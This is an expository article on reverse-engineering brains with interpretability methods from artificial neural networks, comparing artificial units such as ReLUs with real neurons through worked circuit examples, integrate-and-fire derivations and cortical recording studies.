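# Reverse-engineering brains with the methods used on artificial neural networks, and how alike their neurons are

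## Real neurons, artificial units and what reverse-engineering a network means

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Engineers choose an arrangement of units and a training procedure, which adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, until the network does its task well. Because engineers do not write the rules by which the network recognises a face or continues a sentence, even the people who trained it do not automatically know how it does so. The field of interpretability tries to find out by taking trained networks apart.

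Some neuroscientists hope to use the same methods on brains, or on artificial networks that behave like parts of brains. Their hope rests partly on the resemblance between artificial units and nerve cells. The units began as simplified models of nerve cells, and researchers still dispute how much of the cell they capture.

### The neuron

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, depending on what arrives, sends a signal itself. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. Many of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which is 2 to 5 millimetres thick.

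The most common excitatory cell in the cortex is the pyramidal cell, named for its cone-shaped cell body. One long dendrite grows from the top of the cell body and several shorter ones grow from the base, and all of them branch. Other neurons make contact with these branches at junctions called synapses, and a single cell may have thousands. One fibre, the axon, carries the cell's output to synapses on other neurons.

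When a signal reaches the end of an axon, the axon releases molecules called neurotransmitters into the gap at the synapse. At an excitatory synapse, they push the voltage of the receiving cell towards its firing threshold. At an inhibitory synapse, they make firing less likely. These small voltage changes spread along the branches to the cell body and combine there, whether they come from many synapses at once or from one synapse several times in quick succession. The neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon, only if the total crosses the threshold.

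A single spike carries little information about strength, but a neuron can signal strength through its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Maggots have a neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires more the further the maggot's body stretches. A firing rate leaves out the timing of individual spikes, which may also carry information.

### The artificial unit

An artificial unit keeps the adding-up and the threshold and drops nearly everything else. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products together, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

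y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, b is the bias, and w·x is shorthand for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …. A positive weight corresponds to an excitatory connection and a negative weight to an inhibitory one (Mehlig, 2019, *Machine learning with neural networks*). The bias is the threshold with its sign reversed, so with a bias of −2, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 2 for the total to be positive.

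Writing z for the total, three choices of f matter for the comparison with neurons:

- Step function: f(z) = 1 if z is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.
- Logistic function: f(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.
- Rectified linear function: f(z) = max(0, z). A unit that uses it is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Suppose a unit has weights 0.5, −1 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.2, and receives the inputs 2, 1 and 3. The total is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) − 0.2 = 1.0. For this total, the step function gives 1, the logistic function gives 0.73, and the ReLU gives 1.0. The table adds one case with a stronger excitatory input and one with a stronger inhibitory input.

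| Inputs | Total | Step | Logistic | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 4, 1, 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 2, 3, 3 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

A step unit resembles a neuron that either spikes or stays silent at a given moment, and a logistic unit gives the probability that the neuron spikes. The output of a ReLU most naturally represents a firing rate, since it cannot fall below zero and grows with the input. The step unit gives the same output for the first and second rows, whereas the ReLU's output doubles. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) described preserving relative intensities from layer to layer as an advantage of rectified units. Measurements are needed to determine whether a real neuron follows any of these curves. In all three formulas, the output depends only on the present inputs.

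### From 1943 to the ReLU

The artificial unit goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), who set out to show in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* that networks of neurons can carry out the operations of propositional logic. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a short window, and that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. They also assumed that the only significant delay is at the synapse and that the wiring never changes. A negative weight in an artificial unit subtracts from the input instead of blocking firing outright, but they proved that the two kinds of inhibition are interchangeable if the network can be rewired and exact timing is ignored. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the framework is "complete rubbish" as an account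 of nervous systems, but engineers found it useful. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine whose weights changed in response to its own errors.

The step function then became an obstacle to training networks of several layers. The standard training method, backpropagation, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, but a step is flat almost everywhere, so a small change usually alters nothing. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s turned to smooth S-shaped functions, but these flatten out at both ends, and the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers. *Why Rectified Power Unit Networks Fail and How to Improve It* (2024) traces this sequence. The ReLU avoids the fading because its slope is 1 wherever the unit is on. Alston Householder had already used the function in 1941 in a theory of nerve-fibre networks. *Principles and Practice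 of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) credits its introduction to Kunihiko Fukushima, who put it into a vision network in 1969.

The ReLU was revived around 2010. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) trained networks with three hidden layers to classify distorted images of characters and found an error rate of 32.64% with ReLUs, against 36.46% with an S-shaped function. In a later interview, quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Bengio recalled that his group tried the ReLU because it was "more biologically plausible". But it stayed in use because it made networks easier to train, so its success in engineering is not evidence about how real neurons work.

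### Taking a trained network apart

Reverse-engineering a network means working out the method it uses from its weights and activity. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into decomposing the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. If a proposal fails, the researcher revises it or divides the network differently. The method can be surprising. One small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, where a person would add and carry.

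An invented example illustrates the vocabulary. Two ReLUs, both with a bias of zero, take input from a three-by-three patch of pixels, each either bright (1) or dark (0). Unit V has a weight of +2 on each pixel of the left column and −1 on the other six, so it responds to a bright vertical edge on the left. Unit H has a weight of +2 on each pixel of the bottom row and −1 on the others, so it responds to a bright horizontal edge along the bottom. V and H feed a third ReLU, the corner unit C, which has a weight of +1 on each and a bias of −6.

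| Patch | V | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left column bright | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom row bright | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Both bright, forming an L | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| All nine pixels bright | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to. For V it is a vertical edge, and for C it is a corner. Sometimes only a weighted combination of many units tracks a property, and researchers call this combination a direction in the network's activity. Researchers have not settled on one definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve the word "feature" for elements that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. The broader definition given first is enough for comparing networks with brains.

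A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. V, H and C form one, and its weights show how it works. Either edge alone brings the input to C up to 6, which the bias cancels exactly, while both together bring it to 8, which is 2 more than the bias cancels.

Ablation means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. If V is held at zero, the L gives C a total of 4 − 6, so C stays silent. No other patch can activate C either, since H never exceeds 6. This proves that C depends on V, but not that V detects an edge. If V instead put out 4 for every image, C would still respond to the L, and silencing V would still stop the response. Showing the bottom row alone would distinguish the two cases, because C would respond only if V were the constant unit.

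Researchers can also search for the input that most excites a unit. For C, the search can start with a dark patch, where the total is −6, and repeatedly brighten whichever pixel raises the total most. Brightening the pixel at the bend of the L raises it to −2. Each of the four remaining pixels adds 1, and no pixel outside the L raises the total, so the search ends at the complete corner with a total of 2. In a real network, a computer makes small changes to all the pixels together, following the slope of the unit's response. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that this establishes a causal link, because everything in the resulting image is there to make the unit more active. A common alternative is to look through real images for those that excite the unit most. Either method shows a peak of the unit's response, but the unit may have others. One unit in an image-recognition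 network responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Trained networks contain circuits of roughly this kind. In the same image-recognition network, InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues studied units that respond to curves at particular angles. Each receives input from simpler curve units through five-by-five grids of weights. If a simpler unit responds to a similar angle, the positive weights in its grid trace out the curve. If it responds to the opposite angle, the weights along the curve are negative. The researchers then set weights by hand based on this interpretation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

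### Predicting, simulating and explaining

People who say they understand a network or a brain may mean that they can predict its activity, simulate it, or explain its computation. A model may achieve one of these and fail at another.

Predicting activity means saying what a unit or neuron will do for a given input. Nine pixels, each bright or dark, make 512 possible patches, so a table of 512 rows predicts the corner unit perfectly. Only five rows have values above zero, those for the L itself and for the four versions missing one pixel from an arm. No part of the table describes edges or corresponds to V or H.

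Simulating the system means running a model whose parts stand for the system's parts, so that it reproduces the inner activity as well as the output. Anyone with the weights of V, H and C can do this, and can silence V in the simulation, without noticing that the circuit detects corners. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) argues that scientists would hesitate to say they understood a detailed neural circuit if simulating it were the only way to predict behaviour. The paper takes its standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, for whom understanding an equation meant being able to say something about its solutions without solving it.

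An explanation of the computation describes how the system gets from input to output in terms a person can use. In the invented circuit, C responds when both edges are present because neither alone can overcome its bias. We can also use this explanation to predict the effect of a change nobody has tried: if the bias were raised from −6 to −3, either edge would be enough. But it leaves out the weak response to an L with a pixel missing. In a similar case from vision research, Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of stereo images, which requires finding which points in the two images belong together. According to *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019), they traced the weights and found that the network relied mainly on negative weights to suppress false matches, and much less on positive weights to pick out true ones.

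Large networks may not have explanations of this sort. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that researchers can inspect every weight of a trained network and still not grasp how it works. They compare tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules to avoid ever losing, with Go, for which nobody has found a short set of rules. If brains are like Go, they argue, neuroscientists would do better to study how brains learn than to describe what they have learned. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting that even if a network has no satisfying description, it should at least have a description shorter than a full list of its weights and activity. Both views could be right, since a description can be far shorter than the weights and still too long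 for anyone to hold in mind. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

Researchers also disagree about how much prediction contributes to explanation. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest in predicting the brain's responses to films, holds that neither prediction nor explanation implies the other, but that an adequate explanation should generate successful predictions. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) supports starting with prediction on practical grounds, because models that prioritize particular interpretable features have consistently predicted large-scale brain activity poorly. On this view, it makes sense to fit an accurate network first and then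 look for the explanation inside it.

McCulloch and Pitts noted in 1943 that any behaviour their calculus can express can come from indefinitely many differently wired networks. An artificial network may therefore match a brain circuit's responses but produce them in a different way, so an explanation of the artificial network is only a hypothesis about the brain until someone tests it there.

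## Why some neuroscientists expect the study of artificial networks to help explain brains

Some neuroscientists think artificial networks are a good place to start for four reasons, although a network can supply only a hypothesis about the brain. Brains and trained networks pose the same kind of problem, networks are far easier to experiment on, similar tasks may lead both to similar solutions, and researchers can use networks to test their methods. Only the third reason requires brains and networks to compute in similar ways.

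### Neither system comes with a design

Nobody designed the way a brain or a trained artificial network recognises a face. In both, a learning process adjusted a great many connections, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those connections do. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) described this as a challenge shared by machine learning and neuroscience, and Ba (2025) makes the same case in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, drawing on work on animal recordings.

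A single neuron or unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Some dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to how valuable an event is and to how much it stands out. Ba's group separated these two signals with an artificial network that splits a neuron's activity into a few recurring response shapes. The network is a kind of sparse autoencoder, which describes activity as the sum of a few components picked from a larger set. Sparse autoencoders later became a popular way to find features in language models, so both fields now use closely related tools on the same problem.

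Researchers in both fields also face the same problem when they disable part of a network to find out what it does. When neuroscientists briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with language models, in which later parts partly make up for the loss when researchers remove an attention head (a component that passes information between words). The effect of removing a part therefore depends on both what the part did and how the rest of the system reacts.

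Sharing a problem with machine learning helps neuroscience only if somebody can solve it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability rests on the belief that trained networks have a description people can understand. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on how neuroscience has taken up prediction while machine learning has taken up causal explanation, warns that in the worst case, the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible combination of 30 neurons would take about a billion experiments, and for 300 neurons the number has 91 digits. Real circuits may be much easier to understand, for instance if they consist of parts that barely affect one another.

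Lillicrap and Kording advise studying how brains learn because they expect the rules of development and learning to be simpler than what a brain has learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Attempts to compress such networks have trouble getting below about 100,000 numbers, still far too many for anyone to read. For brains, they point to the human genome, which holds at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant or irrelevant to the brain. They acknowledge that brains could be easier to understand than artificial networks if brains are more modular, noisier or closer to linear.

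The comparison also leaves out evolution. Artificial networks typically start from random weights, whereas evolution has shaped an animal's brain before it learns anything. Serre and Pavlick (2025) suggest in *From Prediction to Understanding* that this difference helps explain why larger AI models can get better at prediction without coming closer to the brain's mechanisms. The comparison is probably weakest for the circuits that genes specify most closely.

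### What researchers can do to a network but not to an animal

Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and studies how artificial networks work internally, listed his advantages over neuroscientists in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). The table shows the main ones.

| Task | In an artificial network | In an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity | Every unit, for millions of stimuli, without noise | A limited number of neurons and stimuli, with noise and tiring synapses |
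| Know the connections | Every weight, including its sign and size | At best a connectome, without the strengths of the connections |
| Study every part of early vision | About 1,000 distinct units in InceptionV1 | About 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex alone |
| Find the stimulus that excites a cell most | Follow the slope of the unit's own response | Search on an artificial stand-in for the neuron |
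| Intervene | Silence or activate any unit, or edit a single weight | Silence or activate neurons with light (optogenetics) |
| Repeat and share | Anyone can return to exactly the same unit | Every brain differs, and access to a neuron soon ends |

Sharing a network is important because it lets researchers check each other's findings. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and anyone who doubts this can rerun the test. Grace Lindsay points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers can also change a network partway through training, and that biologists don't have this level of access even to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with one of the simplest nervous systems.

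One of the advantages comes from a difference between networks and brains. InceptionV1 has few distinct units because it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that a brain cannot copy weights from place to place. A researcher who studies all 1,000 units has therefore studied a simpler object than the visual cortex.

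Neuroscientists can gain some of this access by fitting an artificial network to a neuron's responses and experimenting on the network. Olah doubts that this gives the same causal evidence, because an image that strongly excites the network may contain details that affect the artificial units but not the neuron.

In a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that researchers who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand brains either. A neuroscientist in the audience, writing in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), agreed with both points but thought they missed what the audience cared about. People who want to understand intelligent systems in general have tended to leave for AI research, while those who stayed in neuroscience want to understand animals.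 The neuroscientist would still rather understand a worm, and a hostile question to Olah drew applause. This objection stands unless what researchers find in language models also holds for animals.

### Similar tasks may lead to similar solutions

Researchers often find the same features and circuits in separately trained networks, a tendency known as universality. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which networks learn the same algorithm but represent it differently, from a strong form, in which the representations also match. If the weak form extends to brains, an artificial network can suggest what a brain circuit computes. If the strong form does too, the network can also suggest which patterns of activity to look for in the brain.

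*Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a preprint, builds a two-pathway research programme on this idea. In the Mechanism-to-Brain pathway, researchers work out how a network performs a task and derive a hypothesis about neurons. In the Brain-to-Mechanism pathway, they start from a known match between a network and brain recordings, then look inside the network for components that could carry out the same computation. If the model doesn't match the data, they revise both their analysis of the network and their hypothesis about the brain. The preprint calls networks "computational model organisms", by analogy with the flies and mice used in biology.

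Serre and Pavlick describe how an artificial network can suggest a hypothesis about the brain. In a language model, adding one fixed pattern to the activity for "good" produces "bad", and adding another produces the Spanish "bueno". The same patterns work in other contexts. If human concepts are organised this way, the difference in brain activity between a word and its opposite should be similar for many words, and scientists could test this with brain imaging or electrodes. Researchers also found units in an artificial vision network that detect borders between fine and coarse texture before they found similar neurons in the mouse visual cortex.

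The main evidence for convergence comes from comparing many networks with brain recordings. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reports that networks that do better at vision, hearing or language tasks tend to predict brain activity better. In several domains, early layers also match early cortical areas, and later layers match later areas. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) also found that better-performing language and vision models match brain activity more closely, and interprets this as convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar organs. But these comparisons usually predict each neuron's activity from a weighted mixture of many units, so they do not show that any single unit resembles any single neuron.

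Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, a match between mixtures implies a match between single units. To see why, suppose network A has a layer of two ReLUs whose totals are z₁ and z₂, while the ReLUs in network B have the totals z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Before the ReLUs act, simple sums convert either network's totals into the other's. The ReLUs then drive the networks apart:

| Totals in A | Outputs of A | Totals in B | Outputs of B |
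|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

B now gives the same outputs in both cases, so no formula can recover A's outputs from them. If B's totals had been 2z₁ and 3z₂, the match would have held. So if simple sums convert one network into the other at both this layer and the next, the units must match one to one, provided the task uses each unit's switch between on and off.

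The theorem also covers layers in which the task needs only some of the units. If no network of the same design can do the task using fewer than m units in that layer, then at least m of A's d units have counterparts in B. With 100 units and a task that needs 80, at least 80 units match. Harder tasks need more units, so more of the units must match.

According to a second theorem, if two networks match at the final layer and have no redundant units, their units also match at the earlier layers, with extremely rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably "mathematically inevitable" for such networks, but they leave open whether brains meet the conditions. The proofs cover networks of ReLUs or softplus units (a smoothed ReLU), so they apply to a brain only as far as its neurons, or parts of them, behave like these units. Brains may also be too redundant for the theorem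 to apply. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice preparing a movement, in which each half of one motor area could maintain the preparatory activity, and one half could restore it in the other after a brief silencing.

Better performance may make networks more like brains only up to a point. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that as vision networks reached or passed human accuracy, their match to primates levelled off and sometimes worsened.

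Bosch and colleagues suggest instead that vision networks may resemble human brains because they faced similar conditions, and not because every capable system develops the same representations. Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs that people took of human surroundings, often with categories that people had named. Bees, which see ultraviolet but not red, need to represent different things. Even networks trained on human photographs differ systematically from people, since most rely more on texture than on shape, and people do the opposite. If Bosch and colleagues are right, such a network is a better source of hypotheses about people than about mice. They propose training networks on much more varied data to find out where the resemblance ends.

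A network can also predict data accurately without learning the mechanism that produced it. Serre and Pavlick cite models that accurately predicted simulated planetary orbits but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that the models had not learned Newton's laws. If a network can fail to learn a mechanism this simple, a good fit to brain recordings is weak evidence that it has learned the brain's mechanisms.

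### Trying out methods where researchers can check the answer

Lindsay's argument holds even if brains and networks compute differently. Neuroscientists already use the same tools on animals that may solve a task in different ways, and she argues they can test those tools on any network that meets the tools' assumptions.

Suppose a network classifies images of handwritten digits with various kinds of noise added. A method called demixed principal component analysis looks for patterns across many units that track only the digit or only the noise. The researcher can then remove any noise patterns it finds from the network's activity and measure accuracy again. The analysis is confirmed if accuracy rises, and was plausible but wrong if it doesn't. Lindsay's scale for grading methods rises from no interpretable result to a vague intuition, then to an insight clear enough to guide an experiment,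 and finally to an insight that the experiment confirms.

She would rather use networks that nobody understands yet than artificial data with a known answer, because researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it. When researchers get an odd result from an animal, they can attribute it to a brain region that nobody recorded. Complete access to a network rules that out, so either the method is at fault or the network has no simple explanation.

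Tests like these have already cast doubt on common tools. In artificial networks, units that respond strongly to one stimulus have mattered much less than expected, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Neuroscientists have long assumed that such a preference shows a neuron is important for processing that stimulus. The Transmitter reports that researchers can change a specific behaviour by altering weights outside the part of the network that their interventions had linked to it. Summaries that reduce activity to a few dimensions can describe a model well on its training data but fail on new data. These failures are consistent with a 2017 study in which neuroscience tools failed to explain a microprocessor.

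A method's failure on an artificial network is clearer evidence than its success. If it goes wrong with perfect data from simple units, it will probably do no better with partial data from neurons, unless brains have some helpful regularity that networks lack. A method that succeeds may still depend on something that differs in brains. Some methods cannot be tested fairly this way because they rely on rhythms or random variation that most artificial networks do not have. Ba asks whether the components his method extracts are the true ones. A test on an artificial network could make him more confident, but could not settle the question for dopamine neurons.

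### Cell diversity, wiring and neuromodulators

Matthew Cobb and the neurobiologist Mac Shine object to the basic comparison between artificial networks and brains. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", and Shine said that no two neurons look alike. Neurons differ in length and in the neurotransmitters they release, and some communicate through electrical currents instead. The units in most artificial networks vary much less. An artificial unit can also usually excite some targets and inhibit others, whereas neuroscientists generally class a real neuron as either excitatory or inhibitory.

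Neuromodulators are chemicals that spread more widely and act more slowly than other neurotransmitters, and they change how whole circuits respond over seconds to minutes. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, calls them "the master switches in the brain". In the invented corner circuit, a neuromodulator that made the corner unit easier to excite would act like the change of bias from −6 to −3. It would turn the corner detector into an edge detector without changing its weights, and a complete wiring map would not show the difference.

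The chemistry can also be very local. Molecules from different branches of a single neuron can determine whether a mouse runs or stops. Shine said of such details, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network."

The objection is strongest against the claim that brains and networks reach similar solutions, because a circuit that neuromodulators retune may use several mechanisms where the network uses one. It barely affects Lindsay's argument, which doesn't depend on that similarity. Modellers can also add some of the missing biology and see whether the mechanism changes. Ramaswamy's team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates, and has proposed adding signals that act like neuromodulators.

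Jenelle Feather, who builds models of perception, told Quanta Magazine that today's networks resemble parts of the brain much more than any earlier models did. Shine thinks it makes more sense to treat the networks as a different kind of information-processing object. Both could be right, since the best available model of a brain area may still be a poor one.

### What would have to be true

The conditions below are a checklist for judging individual studies. A study that relies on just one of the arguments needs to meet only that argument's conditions.

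| Argument | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Brains and networks pose the same problem | Learning, more than genes, set the connections that matter for the behaviour. The circuit has a description short enough for people to use. Researchers can find it without testing every combination of parts. |
| Networks are easier to experiment on | The extra experiments lead to an explanation, and the explanation makes a prediction that someone can test in an animal. If the network stands in for a neuron, it responds as the neuron does to the new stimuli in the experiment. |
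| Similar tasks lead to similar solutions | The animal and the network face similar tasks, inputs and limits. The task is hard enough to rule out most other solutions. The relevant neurons, or parts of them, behave enough like artificial units. Neuromodulators do not switch the circuit to another mechanism partway through. |
| Networks can test methods | The network has the properties that the method relies on, and so does the brain. A new experiment confirms what the method found. Researchers report the failures along with the successes. |

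## When a whole neuron can be treated as one artificial unit

An artificial unit outputs one number for each set of inputs, while a neuron produces a train of spikes. Comparing them requires a rule that converts a neuron's input into a firing rate or a probability of firing. For the simplest spiking model of a neuron, a few lines of algebra give the rule, which is close to a ReLU when the input is strong. Recordings from the visual cortex of cats show a similar relation, with some departures. In 2026 Christopher Lynn, a physicist at Yale, found that a single logistic unit can account for about 90% of a neuron's activity in mice.

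### From input current to firing rate

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron, so it ignores the cell's shape and treats all inputs as arriving at one place. Its membrane stores charge like a capacitor and leaks it like a resistor. If V is the voltage above the resting level, I the input current, R the resistance and C the capacitance, then

τ dV/dt = −V + RI, where τ = RC.

RI is the voltage at which the membrane would settle if the neuron never fired, and τ sets how quickly it approaches that voltage. When V reaches the threshold V_th, the neuron fires and V drops back to zero. V stays at zero for a refractory time t_ref, during which the neuron cannot fire again.

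For a constant current, the firing rate follows in four steps:

1. Starting from zero, the voltage rises as V(t) = RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)).
2. It reaches the threshold when e^(−t/τ) = (RI − V_th)/RI.
3. Taking logarithms gives the time this takes, t = τ ln(RI/(RI − V_th)).
4. Each spike costs this time plus the refractory time, so the rate is r = 1/(t_ref + τ ln(RI/(RI − V_th))).

If RI is no higher than V_th, the voltage never crosses the threshold and the rate is zero.

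The formula does not look like a ReLU, but it nearly becomes one when the input is strong. Write u for V_th/RI, which is small in that case. The logarithm equals u + u²/2 + u³/3 + …, and one divided by this sum is 1/u − 1/2 − u/12 − …. Without a refractory time, and without the terms that shrink as the input grows, the rate is

r ≈ (RI/V_th − 1/2)/τ.

This is a straight line in the input current. The table compares it with the exact rate for τ = 20 ms and V_th = 15 mV, and the last column adds a refractory time of 2 ms. All rates are in spikes per second.

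| RI (mV) | Exact rate, t_ref = 0 | Straight line | Exact rate, t_ref = 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 15.1 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 16 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| 20 | 36 | 42 | 34 |
| 30 | 72 | 75 | 63 |
| 60 | 174 | 175 | 129 |
| 120 | 374 | 375 | 214 |

From 30 mV upwards, the line is within about 4% of the exact rate without a refractory time, but it is inaccurate near the threshold. The neuron is silent up to 15 mV and then reaches 18 spikes per second within a single millivolt, whereas the line rises by about 3 spikes per second for every millivolt. The line reaches zero at 7.5 mV, so a ReLU that followed it would be active between 7.5 and 15 mV, where the neuron is silent. Starting the ReLU at 15 mV with the same slope would fix this, but it would then give 50 spikes per second at 30 mV instead of 72.

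The refractory time causes the opposite problem at high rates. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, but a neuron that must wait 2 ms after each spike cannot exceed 500 spikes per second, and its curve starts to flatten well below that rate. At 60 mV, it fires about a quarter less than the line predicts.

This relation is useful to engineers who want to train a network of ReLUs and then run it on hardware that communicates in spikes. *Linear leaky-integrate-and-fire neuron model based spiking neural networks* (Lu and Xu, 2022) derives a translation between the parameters of the two kinds of unit. The translation works best when a spike subtracts the threshold from the voltage instead of resetting the voltage to zero.

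The type of reset matters, as a neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 shows. If each time step adds 0.6, a reset to zero gives one spike every two steps. Adding 0.9 per step gives the same rate, because the reset discards any voltage above the threshold. With the subtracting reset, the neuron averages 0.6 and 0.9 spikes per step, matching the output of a ReLU. The problem arises only when single inputs are large compared with the threshold, and in cortical cells they are usually small. An excitatory input from one other cell typically raises the voltage by 0.4 to 1 mV, the range that Oviedo and Reyes imitated in slices of rat brain (*Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis*, 2012).

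### Adding inputs in a real cell

Oviedo and Reyes tested whether the firing rates of real neurons add up as those of an integrate-and-fire neuron do. They used an electrode to inject currents into large pyramidal cells from the part of the cortex that handles touch. The currents mimicked the combined input from many excitatory neurons. They compared the response to a given number of inputs with twice the response to half as many.

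The comparison needs a correction for the threshold. Suppose a neuron fires at a rate of 3n − 30 spikes per second for n inputs, so that 20 inputs give 30 spikes per second and 40 inputs give 90. Doubling the response to 20 inputs gives only 60, because it subtracts the 30 twice. Adding 30 back gives the correct 90. With this correction, the firing rates of a simulated integrate-and-fire neuron added up almost perfectly.

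When current entered at the cell body, the real cells mostly fired less than the corrected prediction, and the shortfall grew with the input. Oviedo and Reyes think the likely cause is adaptation, in which slow membrane currents reduce the firing of a neuron that has been active. Below threshold, the voltage rose more than simple addition predicts when there were many inputs. Current injected far out on the dendrite gave more mixed results. So even at the cell body, where a point neuron should be most accurate, the total is not quite a weighted sum, and the output above threshold is not quite a straight line.

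These were slices without natural activity, and the injected inputs were all excitatory. A more realistic test uses an animal that is looking at something.

### Voltage and firing rate in the visual cortex

Carandini and Ferster (2000), in *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded the voltage inside cells of anaesthetised cats while striped patterns drifted across a screen. They analysed 28 cells that preferred stripes at a particular angle. For each cell, they cut the spikes out of the voltage trace and smoothed both the trace and the spike train, which removed changes faster than 24 cycles per second. They then fitted the formula

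firing rate = gain × max(0, voltage − threshold).

This is a ReLU with voltage as its input. The average threshold was −54.4 mV and the average gain was 7.2 spikes per second for each millivolt. With these values, a cell is silent at −56 mV, fires about 14 spikes per second at −52.4 mV, and about 29 at −50.4 mV.

The formula accounted for a median of 52% of the variance in firing rate across the cells. Carandini and Ferster called the fits acceptable but far from perfect. This is a respectable result for a formula with two adjustable numbers per cell, which were the same for every angle and contrast. The fits were worst in cells whose recorded voltage drifted slowly because of the electrode, so the median would probably be higher for healthy recordings alone. However, the smoothing discarded most of the timing of individual spikes, which the formula cannot predict.

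More convincing evidence came from testing the fitted model under a new condition. After a cat has watched a high-contrast pattern for a while, its visual cells respond less. In three cells, Carandini and Ferster fitted the gain and threshold only to responses recorded during exposure to a faint pattern. With the same two values, the model also reproduced the main features of the responses during exposure to a strong pattern, even though the mean voltage had fallen by about 10 mV at the lowest contrasts. The cells responded less because their voltage had dropped, while the rule that turns voltage into firing stayed the same.

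The threshold also makes these cells more selective for angle. Carandini and Ferster measured how far the stripes could turn from the preferred angle before the response fell by half. The average was 38 degrees for the voltage and 23 for the firing rate. Weak responses to the wrong angle stay below the threshold, much as the bias of the invented corner unit cancelled its response to a single edge.

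All of this concerns f, the function that turns an artificial unit's total into an output. The weighted sum that produces the total matched the cells less well. A drifting striped pattern has the same average brightness as the blank screen, so a cell that only adds up light from different parts of the image should keep the same average voltage. But in 14 of 21 simple cells, which respond to light and dark at specific places, the average voltage rose at every stripe angle, so either these cells or the cells that feed them do something besides adding. The effect mostly amplified the response without changing which angle the cell preferred.

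### A sharp threshold and a smooth average

The same cell can follow different curves depending on whether researchers look at single moments or at averages over repeated trials. In *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, Carandini (2004) fitted 22 cells with firing-rate curves that could bend upwards or downwards above the threshold. The average exponent was 1.1, where 1 means a straight line, so the typical cell was close to a ReLU from moment to moment, although the exponent varied a good deal between cells.

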